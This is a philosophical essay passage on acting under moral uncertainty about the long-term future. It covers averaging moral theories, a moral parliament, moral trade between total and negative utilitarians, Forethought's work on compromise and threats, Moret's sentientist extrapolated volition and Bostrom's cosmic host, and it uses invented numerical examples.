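Even with precise definitions, the agent could not choose between policies that serve the aims to different degrees. In this invented example, each number is a change from the present, and a negative number in the second column means more suffering.

| Policy | Suffering reduced | Prosperity added | Understanding added | Equal weights | Suffering × 10 | Understanding × 10 |
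|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relief | 50 | 10 | 5 | 65 | 515 | 110 |
| Economic growth | 5 | 90 | 10 | 105 | 150 | 195 |
| Research on simulated minds | −10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | −20 | 610 |

Relief and growth both satisfy all three imperatives, so the imperatives give no reason to prefer either. Equal weights favour growth, a heavier weight on suffering favours relief, and a heavier weight on understanding favours the simulations. A rule against any increase in suffering would exclude the simulations, but it would also forbid most of what the agent might do to help, because almost every large project makes somebody suffer.

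GATO Framework asks AI systems to balance the principles, as people balance their own needs, but doesn't explain how. Shapiro and colleagues rely on language models to interpret the principles, and recommend that several models judge together. That may work well for everyday requests, where most people would agree on a sensible answer. In a serious conflict between the principles, the models' training would determine how much weight each principle got, and people might not know the weighting until the agent acted on it.

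The constitution can also include human rights, but Shapiro and colleagues recommend that the universal principles override them. A right not to be an unwilling subject of research might then be overridden if the experiment was expected to add enough understanding. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to decide how much suffering, if any, research may cause, and to whom.

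## Acting under moral uncertainty and by compromise

Someone might find total utilitarianism the most convincing view, suspect that nothing makes up for torture, and think that knowledge may be good in itself. She still has to decide what to support. A group whose members are confident but disagree has a similar problem, except that its members can bargain with one another.

### Averaging the theories

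The best-known method treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. A person gives each theory a credence, which is her probability that it is correct. She then works out how choiceworthy each option is on each theory, meaning how strong a reason there would be to choose it if that theory were true. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × C₁(A) + p₂ × C₂(A) + …

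where p₁ is her credence in the first theory and C₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness on that theory. She should choose the option with the highest result.

The Vast future has 1,000,000 units of happiness and 20,000 of suffering, so it scores 980,000 on the total view and −20,000 on the negative view, which gives happiness no value. The Empty future scores 0 on both. If someone divides her credence between these two views, Vast has the higher expected score whenever her credence in the total view is above 2%. Even if she were 97% confident in the negative view, settling the galaxies would still have the higher expected score.

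This result assumes that a unit of suffering matters equally on both views, which a negative utilitarian need not accept. Multiplying all the negative view's numbers by 60 leaves its ranking of futures unchanged, but Vast then scores −1,200,000 on that view and comes out ahead only if her credence in the total view is above 55%. Multiplying them by 1,000 raises this threshold to 95%. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) mentions this problem of comparing value between theories, and adds that on many theories, moral differences cannot be given numbers at all.

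One solution is to score the options on the same scale under every theory, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If Vast and Empty are the only options, the view with more than 50% credence then decides the choice. But if the list also includes a universe with two million units of suffering and no happiness, the gap between Vast and Empty shrinks to a hundredth of the scale on the negative view and about a third on the total view. The method now favors Vast if her credence in the total view is above 3%. It is hard to see why adding an option that nobody would choose should make such a difference.

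Once someone has chosen a common unit for the total and negative views, being uncertain between them works like holding a weighted view. With equal units and a credence of p in the total view, a future's expected choiceworthiness is p × H − S. This ranks futures the same way as H − S/p, so suffering gets a weight of 1/p. MacAskill had moral uncertainty in mind when he estimated that suffering should get four to ten times the weight of happiness. In this two-view model, those weights correspond to credences of 25% and 10% in the total view, though his estimate may take other views into account. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because s-risks seem hard to reduce.

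### Views that take over the calculation

A theory can dominate the average because much more is at stake under it than under its rivals. Someone with a credence of one in a billion in total utilitarianism would still count 10³⁶ of Bostrom's 10⁴⁵ possible lives, vastly more than the eight billion people she should protect under a person-affecting view. This is fanaticism again, but the tiny probability is now the probability that a moral theory is true, which no experiment could estimate more precisely.

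Lexical threshold views cause a worse problem. If she represents suffering beyond the threshold as infinitely bad, even a credence of one in a thousand in such a view makes any future with some risk of that suffering infinitely bad. Almost every available future carries some risk, so almost all of them get the same score and the method can't rank them. If she also gives some credence to a view on which a meaningful life is infinitely good, the sum is undefined. Absolute negative utilitarianism avoids this particular problem because it gives suffering finite weight.

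She could avoid these calculations by acting on the theory she finds most likely. But suppose her credences are 40% in the total view, 35% in the negative view and 25% in a view that gives suffering 60 times the weight of happiness. She would then follow the total view and choose Vast, even though she is 60% confident that it is worse than nothing.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom, working with Ord, suggested a different approach, in which each moral theory is represented in an imaginary parliament by delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under ordinary majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. To prevent this, the delegates act as if each motion's chance of passing were equal to its share of the vote, although the motion with the most votes wins.

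Suppose the total view has 60 seats and the negative view has 40. The motions are Vast, Empty, and a version of Vast in which preventing all the suffering reduces happiness by 50,000 units. Total utilitarian delegates value Vast at 980,000 and the third motion at 950,000. But if each side votes for its favourite, they expect only a 60% chance of Vast, which is worth 588,000 to them. They therefore agree to the third motion, as do the negative utilitarian delegates, who consider a universe without suffering as good as an empty one.

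Neither side had to compare its units with the other's to reach this agreement. The smaller side's influence depends on its size. The negative utilitarians needed at least four of the hundred seats to obtain the agreement. If they had held only three, the total utilitarians would have refused, because a 97% chance of Vast is worth slightly more to them than the 950,000 they get from the agreement.

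A lexical view no longer takes over completely, though its delegates would trade their votes on every other subject for a tiny reduction in the risk of torture. The model does not specify which motions the delegates may propose or how they divide the gains from a deal. It therefore seems better at keeping one theory from dominating than at producing a precise answer.

### A bargain over the Vast future

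Ord compares uncertainty within one person to disagreement between people, but points out the important difference that people who disagree have a default, the outcome if they make no deal. Nobody will freely accept a deal that seems worse to them than the default.

He defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better for it.

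Total and negative utilitarians could make a similar deal about the Vast future. Suppose total utilitarians control the spaceships, so by default they would settle the galaxies and let the suffering happen.

| Outcome | H | S | Total: H − S | Negative: −S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 980,000 | −20,000 |
| Prevention costs 10,000 | 990,000 | 0 | 990,000 | 0 |
| Prevention costs 20,000 | 980,000 | 0 | 980,000 | 0 |
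| Prevention costs 50,000 | 950,000 | 0 | 950,000 | 0 |
| No expansion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If preventing the suffering reduces happiness by 10,000 units, total utilitarians gain a net 10,000, and negative utilitarians get everything they want short of an empty universe. If it reduces happiness by 20,000 units, total utilitarians are indifferent.

If the cost is 10,000, however, total utilitarians should prevent the suffering even if nobody asks them to, so negative utilitarians who paid them for it would be wasting their money. The negative utilitarians lack what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing anyway. Real trade begins only when the cost exceeds 20,000. At a cost of 50,000, total utilitarians lose 30,000, so negative utilitarians would have to offer them something worth more than that, such as labour or political support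 for the settlement.

People who value knowledge for its own sake could join the deal. When prevention takes 10,000 units, total utilitarians could give up to 10,000 units of happiness to research without ending up worse off than with no deal. Suppose they give 5,000, that each unit of resources would otherwise have produced one unit of happiness, and that the value of knowledge is again 1,000 times the base-10 logarithm of the resources spent on it. The research is then worth about 3,700 to those who value knowledge, and total utilitarians still gain 5,000. A grant of just 1,000 would have been worth 3,000, so a small grant is enough to satisfy people who value knowledge. They would need to offer something in return, perhaps their skills as engineers. Negative utilitarians would want to exclude experiments on minds that can suffer.

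Even so, strict negative utilitarians may prefer no expansion, though they accept the deal because the default is worse. Under their formula, expansion is as good as an empty universe only if prevention is certain to eliminate suffering. A 1% chance that prevention fails completely leaves 200 units of expected suffering, which no amount of happiness or knowledge can offset.

The outcome depends heavily on who controls the ships. If negative utilitarians could veto settlement, the default would be an empty universe and this deal would offer them nothing. Total utilitarians would have almost a million units to gain from settlement, but they could get permission only by reducing suffering somewhere else, for instance by promising to end 300 units of suffering on Earth that would otherwise continue.

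### Making people keep their word

Each side also has to know that the other is keeping its promise. Ord suggests regular checks, or deposits that people lose if they break the agreement. These work for agreements about a friend's diet or a charitable donation, but they would be much harder to arrange for a fleet that had already left for another galaxy.

He adds that consequentialists may be especially hard to trust. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't damage anyone's reputation, then under most consequentialist theories it is wrong to keep a promise when breaking it would do more good. Strict total utilitarians who had agreed to spend 50,000 on preventing 20,000 units of suffering should, by their own theory, stop once the ships were safely away.

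The prospect of a deal can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who takes up eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. A settler could likewise plan for more suffering than she needed so that others would offer her more to prevent it, which would be close to extortion.

Moral trade has had some practical success. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of voters in different states offer and match vote swaps. Repledge was set up before the 2012 election to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charities instead. It closed before making any matches, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions.

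Vinding favours cooperation between altruists with different values. For example, people who put suffering first could work to prevent s-risks in ways that others also welcome, instead of opposing projects that others think important. Such cooperation directly represents only the people who take part, so animals and future minds depend on someone speaking for them. It also depends on reputation, since people who undermine their partners soon lose them, and that may be enough within a community of researchers and donors. But people known to care intensely about suffering are obvious targets for extortion, and goodwill would offer them little protection from someone able to create suffering on a cosmic scale.

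### Dividing up the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether bargains on that scale could make the future go very well if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, had the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. That minority would have to trade with everyone else.

In one example of compromise, most people get the comfortable utopia they want in the Milky Way, and a smaller group of total utilitarians gets every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want, since the total utilitarians give up only one galaxy out of billions. But anyone who puts reducing suffering first would need a rule that applied everywhere, because dividing up space does nothing about suffering in other people's galaxies.

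People with different aims can also benefit from the same resources. Hedonists and people who value wisdom could create minds that are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose each group controls one galaxy and could get 100 units of what it values by using it only for its own aim. If a galaxy of blissful and wise minds were worth 90 units to each group, filling both galaxies with them would give each group 180 units instead of 100.

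Trade achieves much less when both groups value each extra galaxy as much as the last and no hybrid use of resources would suit them both. Forethought gives the example of people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. Each group would probably do almost as well by keeping its own share as by trading. If two such groups started with half the resources each, neither could expect to get much more than half of what it wanted.

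These bargains represent whoever has power when they are made. People who care about digital minds could pay others to treat them better, and this might be cheap, but the minds might have no say. If a few people seized control beforehand, most moral views might have nobody to represent them. Under majority rule, a majority might ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* mentions the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as bans on the best goods money can buy.

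Forethought expects superintelligence to help enforce agreements by making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would keep settlers from abandoning an agreement to prevent suffering once they are out of reach. Unfortunately, someone who could bind herself to keep a promise could probably also bind herself to carry out a threat.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

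Threats that people carry out could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose each unit of resources used to carry out threats creates as much suffering as a unit used elsewhere creates happiness. For a total utilitarian, the future becomes worse than nothing when threats take up more than half of all resources. If suffering counts 60 times as much as happiness, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. Forethought therefore thinks it worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but isn't sure that a legal system able to stop them would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

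### Counting every sentient being

Animals have nothing to trade, so a bargain protects them only if one of the parties cares about them. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes representing them directly. He starts from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

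Moret objects that this plan directly considers only the wishes of humans who exist now. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory that considered only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men. Everyone else would have to hope that those people would care about them after reflection. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on human goodwill, since people already make billions of them suffer for food.

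His Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. For example, the superintelligence would model a squirrel's mind, without changing the real squirrel, to work out what the squirrel would want if it could understand and reflect much more.

Future beings would get a say as soon as they existed. Moret rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who will exist after the superintelligence acts, because the superintelligence could then create enormous numbers of minds with very easily satisfied wishes and ignore the rest of us. Under his rule, the beings who already exist influence which minds come next, and the idealised models of those beings would account for the newcomers having a say too. Merely possible people have no say, so a total utilitarian's case for creating 10⁴⁵ lives would count only as far as existing beings,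 on reflection, wanted those lives to exist.

Moret thinks his rule would make s-risks from the superintelligence's own actions almost impossible, because the victims' desire not to suffer would count from the moment they existed. But that might be too late. A computer powered by a star could run vast numbers of lives in a fraction of a second, so the superintelligence would have to predict how new minds would feel before it ran them.

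Another difficulty is that there are more than a million ants for every human, so if each had an equal say, the result would depend mostly on what an idealised ant would want. Moret accepts that nobody knows what such preferences would be like, but replies that any being's desire to avoid extreme suffering would be very strong, so large groups of potential victims would outweigh odd or violent wishes. That offers some protection against torture, but much less against milder harms, such as humans losing things they value.

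The superintelligence would enforce all this itself, so nobody would have to trust anyone else to keep a bargain. But it would have to succeed on the first attempt, and Moret acknowledges that a near miss or a reversed goal could do more harm than it would under the human-only plan. A superintelligence that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A hostile rival could also threaten any of the beings the superintelligence was trying to protect. Moret adds that campaigning for the proposal might provoke a backlash from people who want to include only humans, and leave animals worse off. He concludes that the moral reasons for including animals are very strong, but that it is unclear whether anyone should attempt the plan.

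### Norms that humans did not make

All these proposals start with beings on Earth. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers what humans might owe to more powerful beings elsewhere. He calls them the cosmic host, meaning the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include alien civilisations, gods, or beings running a simulation that contains us. He thinks a host probably exists. His definition is very broad and even includes superintelligences that humans may create later.

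Members of the host might share norms because their values converged or because they dealt with one another directly. They might also cooperate without meeting, by predicting one another's choices. Two civilisations that cared about what happened in each other's regions could each respect the other's wishes at home, expecting the other to do the same. This reciprocity could enforce some norms. Simulators could enforce norms more directly, by changing or ending our world.

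Bostrom doesn't claim to know whose preferences would count most. He mentions possible rules: one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of usable energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He thinks humans shouldn't choose the rule they find fairest and insist on it. But these rules would treat victims very differently. With one vote per civilisation, for example, farmed animals would have no vote of their own.

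He recommends humility, and wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and respects their norms. Moderate goals would make this easier. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A total utilitarian who values every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble at slightly better odds, so others might find a superintelligence with that aim hard to cooperate with.

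A host strong enough to reward cooperation could also threaten punishment, which would be a reason to obey it but would not show that its demands were right. Bostrom suggests that if there are objective moral truths, such advanced beings are probably better placed than we are to discover them. But according to his orthogonality thesis, beings who knew those truths might still not care about them. Someone whose priority is reducing suffering would want to know what the host's norms allow its members to do to weaker minds, but nobody has any evidence about this.
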